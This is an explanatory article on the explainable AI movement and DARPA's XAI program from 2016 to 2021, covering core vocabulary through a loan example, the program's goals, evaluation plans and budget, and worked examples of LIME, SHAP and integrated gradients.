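# The explainable AI movement and DARPA's XAI program, 2016 to 2021

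## What is explainable AI, and why did it become a cause around 2016?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the effort to build AI systems whose outputs come with reasons that people can understand. It is also the name of a research program that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran from 2017 to 2021. Computer scientists had worked on the problem on and off since the 1970s. Around 2016, military funding, free software, a European law and a piece of investigative journalism brought it wider attention.

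The field's vocabulary is easiest to learn from a single example. A woman applies for a bank loan, and the bank relies on a computer model and turns her down.

### The vocabulary, through one refused loan

The bank's model was trained on past loans rather than programmed with written rules for who gets a loan. Programmers collected, say, 200,000 old loans with a record of whether each borrower repaid. They then ran a training algorithm, which repeatedly adjusted the numbers inside the model (its parameters) until the model's outputs came close to the recorded outcomes. The model uses a new applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the chance of default, and the bank refuses anyone above a cut-off.

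An interpretable model is simple or structured enough for a person to follow directly. Suppose a lender's model is a short scorecard: two points for a missed payment in the past year, two points for debts above half a year's income, one point for less than a year in the current job, and refusal at three points. An applicant who missed a payment in March and changed jobs in June can add up her three points and see why she was refused. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, users can't reasonably be expected to understand it, even if they can inspect every weight. They added that interpretability depends on the audience, since an engineer may be able to read a diagram that means nothing to a customer.

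A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The scorecard above would be a black box to the woman if the bank refused to show it to her, though the bank's own staff could read it easily. A model with millions of parameters is a black box even to the staff, including the people who trained it, so disclosing it would do very little to help anyone understand it.

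A bank that wants to keep a model too complex to understand directly can add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training. The bank might run a second program that changes the woman's details a little at a time, records how the output moves, and reports that the missed payment counted most against her. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a medical example. A model predicts that a patient has the flu, and their program lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can then compare that list with what she knows about flu.

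Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation covers the model's overall behavior. Income may matter most across all applicants, but this woman's income is adequate, and she was refused because of the missed payment. A correct global explanation can therefore mislead her about her own refusal, and she can learn little from a correct local one about how the bank treats everyone else.

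Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did, not how convincing it sounds. Suppose the bank writes to the woman that her debts were too high, when the input that tipped the model's output was her postcode. She may well believe the letter even though it is wrong. Someone with access to the model could check by setting her debts to zero, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the refusal stands. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, so they asked only that it match the model's behavior on cases close to the one being explained. A short explanation of a large model leaves something out, and much of the field's later debate is about whether the missing part matters.

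The remaining terms concern the person who uses the system. A mental model is a user's picture of how a system works and what it will do next. The loan officer handling the woman's file may believe that any recent missed payment leads to a refusal. Researchers can test that belief by asking the officer to predict the model's output on ten new files. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for DARPA's program, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) considered prediction tasks like this, followed by interviews, a promising way to study mental models.

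Appropriate trust means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. If the bank's model gets 90 of 100 applications right, an officer who always follows it makes 10 mistakes. An officer who overrules it 20 times and catches 5 of its errors also reverses 15 correct outputs. With the 5 errors missed, that makes 20 mistakes. An officer does better than the model only if most of the outputs they overrule are wrong. An explanation that makes everyone trust the model more would help the officer who overrules it too often, but not the one who already follows it every time.

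This distinction was already blurred in the founding documents. Ribeiro and colleagues separated trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Their starting concern was too little trust, since people will not use a model they distrust. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the program, aimed for users to "appropriately trust" AI systems, which also covers the problem of too much trust.

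### From printed rules to millions of numbers

It was often easy to find out how early AI systems reached their conclusions. Many were expert systems, in which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing infections, is the standard example. Such a program applies one readable rule after another, so it can print the rules that led to its conclusion. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) recounted in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* that the developers of medical systems learned early on that doctors would not take a machine's diagnosis on faith, so they built in explanations.

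Such a trace is almost guaranteed to be faithful, because it lists the steps that led to the answer, but it is not always useful. According to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), a survey chapter, the traces covered the "why" and the "how" of a conclusion but typically did not account for the user's context, so a specialist and a first-year student could get the same list. Full access to a system's reasoning was therefore not enough by itself for a good explanation, even when the reasoning consisted of readable rules.

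Expert systems faded for other reasons. DARPA judged them too expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of surveys, attributes their decline in the 1990s to the difficulty of writing down experts' knowledge as rules, since much of it is implicit. Machine learning avoided this difficulty by getting the knowledge from data, but the knowledge was no longer in a form that people could read. As DARPA put it, "The problem of explainability is, to some extent, the result of AI's success."

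DARPA counted several older techniques as opaque, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. But deep learning made the problem much bigger. In 2012 *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, described a program that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with considerably lower error rates than the previous best. The program was a deep neural network with 60 million parameters. Such a network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by learned weights, adds up the products, and sends the result to the next layer.

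The network's owners could print every one of its weights, but reading them nonstop at one per second would take almost two years. The reader would still not know why the network labeled a particular photograph a leopard, because no single weight stands for spots or whiskers. After 2012, the most accurate systems were networks of this kind, first for images and soon for speech and text.

Good test scores alone don't show that a bank or hospital can rely on a model. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated this with a case from earlier work on flawed data, a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. A model that relied on the number would score well in testing, because the test data had the same quirk, but would fail on new patients. This would be very hard to spot from the predictions and raw data alone, but a list of the factors behind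 each prediction would show the identification number near the top. Explanations could therefore be useful even for models that were accurate by the usual measure, and the models most in need of checking could be those with suspiciously good scores.

Mueller and colleagues described a more ordinary pressure. An analyst who uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method based on a weighted sum of factors, can show executives why the system seems reasonable and fair, and justify its results to shareholders and regulators. The analyst can't do this with a deep network, however well it performs.

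The phrase "explainable AI" is older than the deep learning boom. In 2004 van Lent and colleagues used "Explainable AI (XAI)" for a feature of Full Spectrum Command, a training game for the US Army. The feature let a player reviewing a finished mission click on a simulated soldier and pick questions about the behavior of the soldier's platoon. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* credits them with the first use of the abbreviation, and DARPA cited their paper when it took up the subject.

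### What came together in 2015 and 2016

Within about eighteen months, groups with quite different concerns all ran into the opacity of automated decisions:

- From 2015 DARPA spent a year surveying researchers, comparing possible research strategies and working out the goals and structure of a program on explanation.
- In February 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues, at the University of Washington, released the paper on LIME, their method for explaining single predictions of any classifier by fitting a simple model around the case in question.
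- On 14 April 2016 the European Parliament gave final approval to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which would apply from 2018, according to the European Commission's *Joint Statement on the final adoption of the new EU rules* (2016), and which some researchers soon read as granting a right to an explanation of automated decisions.
- On 23 May 2016 Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, reported that COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.
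- On 10 August 2016 DARPA published its call for proposals.

These events concerned different people. DARPA had in mind intelligence analysts and operators of autonomous systems, who must act on a machine's output and are responsible for the result. Ribeiro and colleagues had in mind the people who build models and choose between them, as well as users such as the doctor. The European law protects people whose data companies process, and the ProPublica journalists wrote about defendants. In the loan case, the officer wants to know whether to rely on the model this time, while the applicant wants to know whether the bank treated her fairly and what she could change. Both would call the answer an explanation, but there is no particular reason to expect one text to serve both.

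COMPAS fits the group less well because secrecy made it a black box to defendants and the public. Its score draws on 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Northpointe, the company that sold it, gave ProPublica the basics of the formula, which includes factors such as education and employment, but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the formula was also too complex to follow.

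The journalists also did not need an explanation of the score to make their case. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe rejected the analysis. By a different measure, the score treated the groups similarly, since 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with medium or high scores went on to reoffend. A list of reasons for one person's score would have revealed neither pattern, because both appear only in the outcomes of thousands of people.

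In 2017 the computer scientist Ed Felten sorted the complaints into four kinds, a division Mueller and colleagues found especially clear. An algorithm may be confidential, it may be too complex for a layperson to follow, or it may use defensible information and still reach unreasonable or discriminatory decisions. Or people may understand how it works and want to know how it fits a legal or moral code, a complaint Felten called injustice. Mueller and colleagues singled out complexity as the problem XAI methods might help with. That seems to me to fit the events of 2016 too. Researchers could hope to make a neural network easier to follow, but they could not make Northpointe publish a formula or tell a court which kind of error is fairer.

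DARPA's call addressed complexity and came with four years of funding. The term XAI became popular among researchers only after the agency adopted it, according to a 2018 review that *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* cites.

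## What did DARPA ask for in its XAI program?

DARPA briefed prospective bidders the day after it published its call for proposals, and by 26 August 2016 it had posted answers to 51 of their questions. The answers considerably narrowed the program's broad goal, especially on who needed an explanation.

### The goal and the user

DARPA wanted a "suite of new or modified machine learning techniques" that produce explainable models. Together with good ways of presenting explanations, these would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming AI systems. The agency would not fund research that mainly made small improvements to existing practice.

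At the briefing, DARPA listed six questions that users of current systems could not answer: why the system did that, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Explaining a single decision, as LIME does, helps with the first and perhaps the second. The others are much harder, because a user needs to know how the system behaves across many cases, including new ones. DARPA hedged only on the last question, saying that explanations would "perhaps" show how to correct mistakes.

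DARPA called the person with these questions the "end user", defined as someone who depends on an AI system's decisions, recommendations or actions and therefore needs to understand the reasons for them. One example was an intelligence analyst who needs to understand why software that searches large amounts of data picked out certain activity for recommendation. Another was a test operator who tries out a new autonomous system and has to decide how to use it in later missions. On the program's public web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA calls the users "future warfighters".

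One bidder asked whether the user would be a novice or an expert. DARPA replied in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that the user would be "a domain expert, but not a machine learning or AI expert". For the later tests, the agency would choose people with average expertise in the task. The loan officer from the earlier example fits this description. The applicant, who never uses the system, does not fit it, and neither do the programmers who trained the system.

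DARPA also told bidders that they didn't need to tailor explanations to what a particular user knew. It expected users to drill down for more detail instead. This is a little surprising after the expert systems, whose traces took no account of the user. DARPA gave no reason, but I suspect it wanted to keep the tests manageable, because a system that adapts to each user is much harder to compare with others.

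In another answer, DARPA wrote that research on how explanations create trust was in scope, but "the general problem of human-machine trust is out of scope". So a team could study whether reading an explanation of a drone's route helps an operator rely on the drone more sensibly, but not, as a project in its own right, whether watching it complete fifty missions does. A track record might well be a better guide than an explanation to when a system deserves trust, but this rule gave teams little reason to compare them.

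The word "appropriately" was easy to lose. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself*, a news report from that August, presented the problem as people's reluctance to make full use of AI until they trust it not to fail. DARPA's own language to its funders was similar. According to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), AI systems had to explain themselves for "developers, users, and senior leaders to feel confident enough to deploy and use" them. An explanation that shows an analyst that the software is unreliable would serve the goal in the call, but it would do nothing for anyone's confidence in deploying that software. (Why the program aimed at trust at all is a matter for later.)

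### Three ways to make a model explainable

David Gunning, who managed the program, explained its name with Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted to make AI systems easier to understand through effective explanations. The name also reflected an interest in the psychology of how people explain things to each other.

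The choice of "explainable" over "interpretable" mattered in practice because "explainable" can also describe a black box that comes with post-hoc explanations, whereas "interpretable" normally describes the model itself. DARPA called only one of its three strategies "interpretable models".

In its briefing slides, DARPA charted the problem that the strategies were supposed to solve, plotting about fifteen machine-learning techniques by prediction accuracy and explainability. Deep learning was the most accurate and the least explainable, while decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, were the reverse. The call described this as an "inherent tension" between the two.

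The chart contained no measurements. DARPA labeled explainability "notional" and gave neither a scale nor a dataset on which anyone had compared the techniques. In 2019, Gunning and Aha used slightly softer wording, writing that there "seems to be" an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability. Researchers later disputed whether the two conflict at all.

Whether accuracy and interpretability really conflict affects which research is worth funding. If they do, anyone who needs high accuracy has to start with an opaque model and find a way to explain it. Otherwise, it often makes more sense to train an interpretable model, which doesn't need a separate explanation. DARPA planned to fund a variety of techniques so that future developers could choose their own balance. It outlined three strategies but let bidders combine them or propose something else.

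**Deep explanation** meant changing deep networks or their training to produce better explanations. One idea was to adapt photo-captioning software, training a second network to write explanations of the first network's outputs. Slides from a November 2017 DARPA update illustrate this with a system that labels a bird a downy woodpecker and cites its black and white coloring and the red spot on its crown. As the call acknowledged, the second network could write such explanations without explicitly identifying the features the first had used. This is a serious limitation, because the explanation may be true of woodpeckers even if the first network relied on the bark in the background.

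**Interpretable models** meant training a more structured model from the start. One of DARPA's examples was Bayesian Rule Lists, which its inventors had tried on stroke prediction. The algorithm learns a short, ordered list of if-then rules from patient records. A doctor goes down the list until a rule matches the patient, and that rule gives the estimated risk. DARPA wanted such techniques in the program "even if their performance is less than optimal".

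**Model induction** meant experimenting with a finished model as a black box and inferring a simpler, approximate model from its behavior. DARPA's example was LIME. The approach appealed because it needed only a model's inputs and outputs and so could work with almost any model. DARPA also suggested that researchers might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, but did not say that the story had to match what the model had done.

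Bidders also had to design an explanation interface, the part of the system that the user sees. DARPA gave the interface and the model equal weight, and it wanted each team to pair machine-learning researchers with specialists in human-computer interaction. DARPA's example was a 2015 project that had explained a very simple text classifier, and bidders were to do the same for much more complex systems. A dialog with the user was desirable but not mandatory, and DARPA told one questioner that a single-turn explanation would be acceptable if it was perfect.

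### An analyst's videos and an operator's drones

DARPA required each team to work on at least one of two kinds of problem, chosen to cover two branches of machine learning and two military needs.

In data analysis, a system learns from labeled examples to find items of interest in large amounts of video, images and text. DARPA's slide shows a clip that the system has marked as two trucks performing a loading activity. The analyst has to decide whether to report the clip, investigate further or dismiss it as a false alarm. She also has to notice when the system gets worse because the world has changed since its training. DARPA asked for problems in which the explanation would not be obvious from the video alone, which was sensible because an analyst has little need for help with what she can easily see.

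In autonomy, a simulated vehicle such as a drone learns through reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and adjusts its behavior according to the rewards it receives. After a mission, the system explains what it did, and the operator decides which future tasks to delegate to it. DARPA was much more interested in high-level decisions, such as why the drone abandoned a search, than in how it controlled its motors. Real conditions often differ from those the designers planned for, so an explanation of past missions is useful mainly if it helps the operator predict new ones.

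Teams chose their own problems at the start, and these did not need to involve defense. They could work on self-driving cars instead of drones, for example. DARPA kept the program unclassified, expected teams to be able to publish freely, and encouraged them to release their software as open source.

### Developers, psychologists and an evaluator

DARPA divided the work among several developer teams, one team of psychologists and a government evaluator. The developers would build complete systems, each with a model and an interface. The psychologists would summarize existing theories of explanation, advise everyone else, and then write a computational model, a program that predicts how effective an explanation will be. The evaluator would run the comparisons. DARPA already had a candidate in mind for that role and did not invite bids. The job went to the Naval Research Laboratory.

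The program was scheduled to run for four years from May 2017. In the first phase, of 18 months, the developers would test their systems on problems they chose and work with the evaluator on a set of common problems. In the second phase, of 30 months, every team would be evaluated on the common problems each year. At the end, the developers would deliver software libraries and toolkits for others to use.

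The order of the deadlines looks awkward to me. The psychologists owed a draft summary of their theories after six months, the final version after 12, and the computational model after 24. But DARPA also expected the developers to demonstrate working systems at six and 12 months, with the first evaluation starting in month 14. So the developers would have to settle much of their first design before the psychologists had finished telling them what makes a good explanation. They could still use the advice in the second phase if they were willing to change what they had built.

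### How DARPA planned to judge an explanation

DARPA called measuring explanations "a research challenge in its own right". It presented the five measures in its framework as initial ideas. The examples in the last column are invented and use the case of the analyst with the truck videos.

| Measure | What DARPA wanted to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | How users rate the clarity and usefulness of the explanation | The analyst gives it 6 out of 7 for clarity |
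| Mental model | Whether users understand single decisions and the system's strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do | She predicts which of ten new clips the system will flag |
| Task performance | Whether the explanation improves the user's decisions | She throws out more of the false alarms |
| Trust | Whether users rely on the system appropriately in future | She follows it on daytime video and double-checks it at night, when it errs more |
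| Correctability | Whether users can find and correct errors | She notices that it takes buses for trucks and has it retrained |

DARPA treated correctability as "extra credit" because it thought most techniques at the time could not support correcting mistakes. Satisfaction is the easiest of the five to measure, since it takes only a questionnaire, but it is also the least informative, because a clear explanation can satisfy people even when it is wrong. Task performance and trust are closest to the stated goal, but they are hard to test, because a researcher has to put people to work on a realistic task and know the right answers.

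DARPA planned three levels of testing. Teams could do automated checks as often as they liked, recruit online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk perhaps monthly, and run more intensive experiments with people on complex tasks once a year.

For these experiments, Gunning and Aha described four conditions. Some participants would use the explainable system with its explanations switched off, some with full explanations, and some with partial ones. A control group would use a state-of-the-art system that gives no explanations. The control group matters because explanations might help people use a model that is worse to begin with. If analysts judged 70 percent of clips correctly with the explanations off, 76 percent with them on, and 78 percent with the state-of-the-art system, the explanations would help, but the analysts would still do better without the explainable system.

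None of the five measures assesses whether an explanation is faithful to the model. In an answer to bidders, DARPA wrote that an explanation did not need to persuade users that it was correct, "just provide an understandable rationale for the machine's decision". Leaving out persuasion was sensible, because rewarding it would push teams toward explanations designed to overcome an analyst's doubts. An analyst who understands a rationale and rejects it has got what she needs. But DARPA's condition was still weaker than requiring the rationale to be true, since a false rationale can also be understandable.

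The prediction tests would catch some of these cases. If a system has learned to recognize loading docks but its explanation cites the trucks, the analyst will wrongly expect it to flag a truck in an open field. The test will reveal this mistake only if it includes such a clip. In ordinary clips, trucks and docks appear together, so her predictions will be right and the false explanation will score well.

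### What the program cost

DARPA set no funding level for individual awards in its call. At the briefing, it told bidders to expect about 8 to 12 developer teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million per team per year, plus one psychology team. That implies a total of between $6.4 million and $24 million a year for the developers. DARPA eventually picked 11 developer teams.

DARPA's yearly budget documents list XAI separately. The 2018 document lists $11.1 million for fiscal year 2017, which ended only five months after the program began. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for fiscal 2018 and $18.8 million for fiscal 2019. The agency had originally requested $22 million for fiscal 2019. In the same document, it requested $26.1 million for fiscal 2020, citing faster integration of the techniques and wider testing.

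If the 2018 money had all gone to the 11 developer teams, each would have received about $1.6 million. The real average was probably lower, because the budget presumably also paid for the psychologists and the evaluation. XAI received about a quarter of that year's $69.2 million for DARPA's applied research project on AI and human-machine cooperation. Another $15.7 million of the project's money went to Assured Autonomy, a program to guarantee the safety of autonomous systems that learn. DARPA called that program an "outgrowth" of XAI.

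The four yearly figures add up to $73.4 million, but this is not the program's final cost. Only the 2017 and 2018 figures cover years that had ended when DARPA reported them, and the 2020 figure is a request that Congress could have changed. Neither document gives an XAI figure for fiscal 2021, when the program finished, or a total for the whole program.

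## How do the best-known explanation methods work?

The papers introducing LIME, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, SHAP and counterfactual explanations appeared between February 2016 and November 2017. All five methods are post-hoc and local, meaning they explain individual predictions of an already trained model. DARPA used LIME as its example of explaining a trained model without examining its internals.

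Researchers still use these methods. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that SHAP was the most common method in the user studies it covered, with 17 papers, followed by Grad-CAM with 7. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people who work on language software, of whom eight had used SHAP, seven LIME, and six gradient methods such as integrated gradients. *XAI-Arena* (2026) lists counterfactual explanations among the widely used methods, along with SHAP and LIME. These sources mostly describe research, so they are weak evidence of how often banks or hospitals use the methods for real decisions.

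The methods are easiest to compare on a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose a bank scores its applicants on two facts and approves anyone with at least 80 points:

| | High debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| **Low income** | 50 | 60 |
| **High income** | 70 | 90 |

High income adds 20 points for an applicant with high debt and 30 for one with low debt. Low debt adds 10 points for a low earner and 20 for a high earner. If $i$ is 1 for high income and 0 for low, and $d$ is 1 for low debt and 0 for high, the whole model is

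$$f(i,d)=50+20i+10d+10id$$

The last term adds a 10-point bonus for applicants who have both advantages. Most of the methods below are feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its share of the output. The bonus depends on both features together, so the designer of such a method has to choose how to divide it between them.

### LIME: fit a simple model nearby

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and "model-agnostic" means it works with any model. Ribeiro and colleagues first describe the case in components that a person can recognize. For a text, these are words, which are present or absent. For a photo, they are patches of similar pixels, which a program can keep or gray out. The model may use very different features. For the loan, the components could be "income is high" and "debt is low", and removing one means swapping in the other value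 from the table.

The procedure then has four steps:

1. The program makes many variations of the case by removing components at random.
2. It runs the model on each variation and records the output.
3. It gives each variation a weight, which is larger the closer the variation is to the original case.
4. It fits a linear model with only a few terms to the weighted results and reports the coefficients.

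As a formula, the explanation of a case $x$ is

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f$ is the bank's model and $g$ is a candidate for the simple model that imitates it. Each variation is written both as $z$, the input to $f$, and as $z'$, a list of ones and zeros marking which components are present. The sum measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$, giving more weight to errors on variations close to the original. The weights fall as the distance $D$ grows, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity, in practice by ruling out any $g$ with more than a fixed number of terms.

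The 90-point applicant has only four combinations to try, so sampling is unnecessary. Suppose $\sigma$ is such that the applicant's own case has weight 1, a case with one change has weight 1/2, and the case with both changes has weight 1/4. The best fit is then

$$g=45.6+26.7\,i+16.7\,d$$

LIME would report 26.7 for income and 16.7 for debt. Its simple model gives this applicant 88.9 points instead of 90, because a formula without a bonus term cannot match all four scores.

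The result also depends on the width $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is very large, all four cases count about equally and the coefficients approach 25 and 15. If it is very small, the coefficients approach 30 and 20, the points this applicant would lose by changing one feature and keeping the other. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, drew a harder case in which the score rises and falls several times as a single input grows. The fitted line sloped up or down depending on the range they used, so two explanations of the same output could point in opposite directions. They thought the right range depended on what the reader wanted to do with the explanation.

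LIME relies on sampling because 40 components can be combined in over a trillion ways. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares several methods at their standard software settings, uses 5,000 variations per explanation and reports the top ten features. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made the method fairly robust to sampling noise. However, *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for monitoring explanations in working systems, cites later work in which repeated runs on the same prediction gave qualitatively different explanations.

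LIME assumes that the model is roughly linear near the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if it isn't, there may be no faithful linear explanation, though a user can measure the error on the sampled variations and report it. They also noted that the choice of components limits what an explanation can contain. If a model labels sepia-toned photos "retro", graying out patches will not reveal why, because the sepia tone is a property of the whole photo.

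LIME's developers tested its faithfulness on classifiers simple enough to read, so they knew which features mattered (at most ten per case). On average, LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those features. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple text classifiers, but the same check is impossible on a model that nobody can read.

The best-known demonstration of LIME used photos of wolves and huskies. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. No comparison group looked at the photos a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from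 the second look. All the students had also taken a machine-learning course, unlike DARPA's end users.

### SHAP: average over every order

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method based on cooperative game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff.

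Shapley values explain the 90-point applicant's score by comparing it with the 50-point applicant's, starting from low income and high debt and switching one feature at a time. Switching income first raises the score from 50 to 70, and switching debt then raises it to 90, so each adds 20. Switching debt first raises the score from 50 to 60, and switching income then raises it to 90, so debt adds 10 and income adds 30. Income's Shapley value is the average of 20 and 30, which is 25, and debt's is the average of 10 and 20, which is 15. The two values add up to the 40-point gap, and each includes half of the 10-point bonus for having both high income and low debt.

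For any number of features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features and $S$ is any group of them without $i$. The term in brackets is the change in the output when $i$ joins the group. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features, each fraction is 1/2.

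To justify this division over others, Lundberg and Lee named three properties that an attribution should have. *Local accuracy* means that the shares add up to the model's actual output. *Missingness* means that an absent feature gets zero. *Consistency* means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination as before, its share does not fall. They showed that among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME also explains an output this way, but with its usual weights it violates local accuracy or consistency, as the 88.9 points above illustrate.

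The theorem applies only once someone has decided what the model's output is when a feature is "missing". A bank's model cannot usually run without an income figure. Lundberg and Lee's answer was to use the average output, given the features that are present. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical review, notes that the theorem leaves this choice open and that the choice has consequences. In the loan example they are large. Each row below explains the same score of 90 from the same model:

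| What the applicant's score is compared with | Starting score | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50-point applicant | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| The average applicant, if all four types are equally common | 67.5 | 13.75 | 8.75 |
| The average applicant, if income and debt go together, using realistic combinations | 69.5 | 10.75 | 9.75 |
| The same, treating income and debt as independent | 69.5 | 12.75 | 7.75 |

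The last two rows describe a population in which half the applicants have high income, half have low debt, and nine in ten have either both advantages or neither. High earners there usually have low debt, and Lundberg and Lee's definition takes this correlation into account. Their practical estimates, like several earlier methods, can assume that the features are independent, which is much easier to compute. The program then runs the model on many high earners with high debt, whom the bank seldom sees. Neither row is a mistake, but a reader who gets only the two numbers cannot tell which assumption produced them.

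Computing the values exactly is expensive because the number of combinations doubles with every feature. Twenty features already give more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's solution, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression without the complexity penalty and with a different weight:

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

$M$ is the number of features and $|z'|$ is the number that are present. The weight is infinite when all features or none are present, which forces the simple model to match the starting score and the actual score exactly, 50 and 90 in the loan example. Its closest fit to the two mixed cases is then 75 and 65, compared with real scores of 70 and 60, and its coefficients are 25 and 15. In practice the program samples combinations here too, and Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer runs of the model than earlier ways of estimating Shapley values.

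Shapley values for one case do not show whether the features interact. A model with no bonus, $50+25i+15d$, would give the same values for the 90-point applicant, though it would score the 70-point applicant at 75.

In one example, Lundberg and Lee invented a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only fever or only cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, SHAP gives fever and cough a Shapley value of 1 each. A doctor could easily read this as "fever raises the score a little", but without the fever this patient's score would rise from 2 to 5. When Lundberg and Lee had online workers divide the credit in this example and another simple one, the workers agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME or a third method. This supports the claim that SHAP's division seems fair to people, but the experiment did not test whether people can predict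 the model's behavior from it.

### Integrated gradients: add up the slopes

LIME and SHAP can treat a model as a black box, but this takes a lot of computation for photos, which have thousands of pixels. Anyone with access to the network can use its gradient instead, which takes less computation. For each input, the gradient is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay the same. Developers already compute gradients to train networks. Many saliency maps, which are feature attributions for an image drawn as heat maps over its pixels, start from gradients.

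Taking the gradient only at the case itself has two problems. The first is that the slopes may not add up to the gap. In the loan example, if income and debt can take any value between 0 and 1, the slopes for the 90-point applicant are 30 for income and 20 for debt, which add up to 50, but the gap is only 40. The second problem is worse. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a function of one input that climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so the input gets an attribution of zero even though it is the only thing that changed the output.

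Their method, integrated gradients, avoids this by following the whole route from a baseline to the case. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. The attribution for input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the network, $x$ the case and $x'$ the baseline. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case. The integral averages the slope along this line, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the distance the input moved.

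For the 90-point applicant with the 50-point applicant as baseline, income and debt both rise together from 0 to 1. The slope for income is $20+10\alpha$ and the slope for debt is $10+10\alpha$, so

$$\int_0^1(20+10\alpha)\,d\alpha=25,\qquad\int_0^1(10+10\alpha)\,d\alpha=15$$

The total is again exactly 40. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. Developers can use it to check their results, because a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. With two steps, the loan attributions are 27.5 and 17.5, which add up to 45 instead of 40. With 50 steps, they are 25.1 and 15.1, which add up to 40.2. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to get within 5 percent for most networks, and *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses 50.

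Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here, but they don't always. Suppose a bank lends the smaller of two amounts: the 1 that an applicant's income supports and the 3 that her collateral covers. As both amounts rise in proportion from a baseline of zero, income is always the smaller, so integrated gradients give it all the credit for the loan of 1. Shapley values give each amount half the credit, because whichever is added first contributes nothing until the other is added. Sundararajan and colleagues used the same function, the minimum of two inputs, and acknowledged that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

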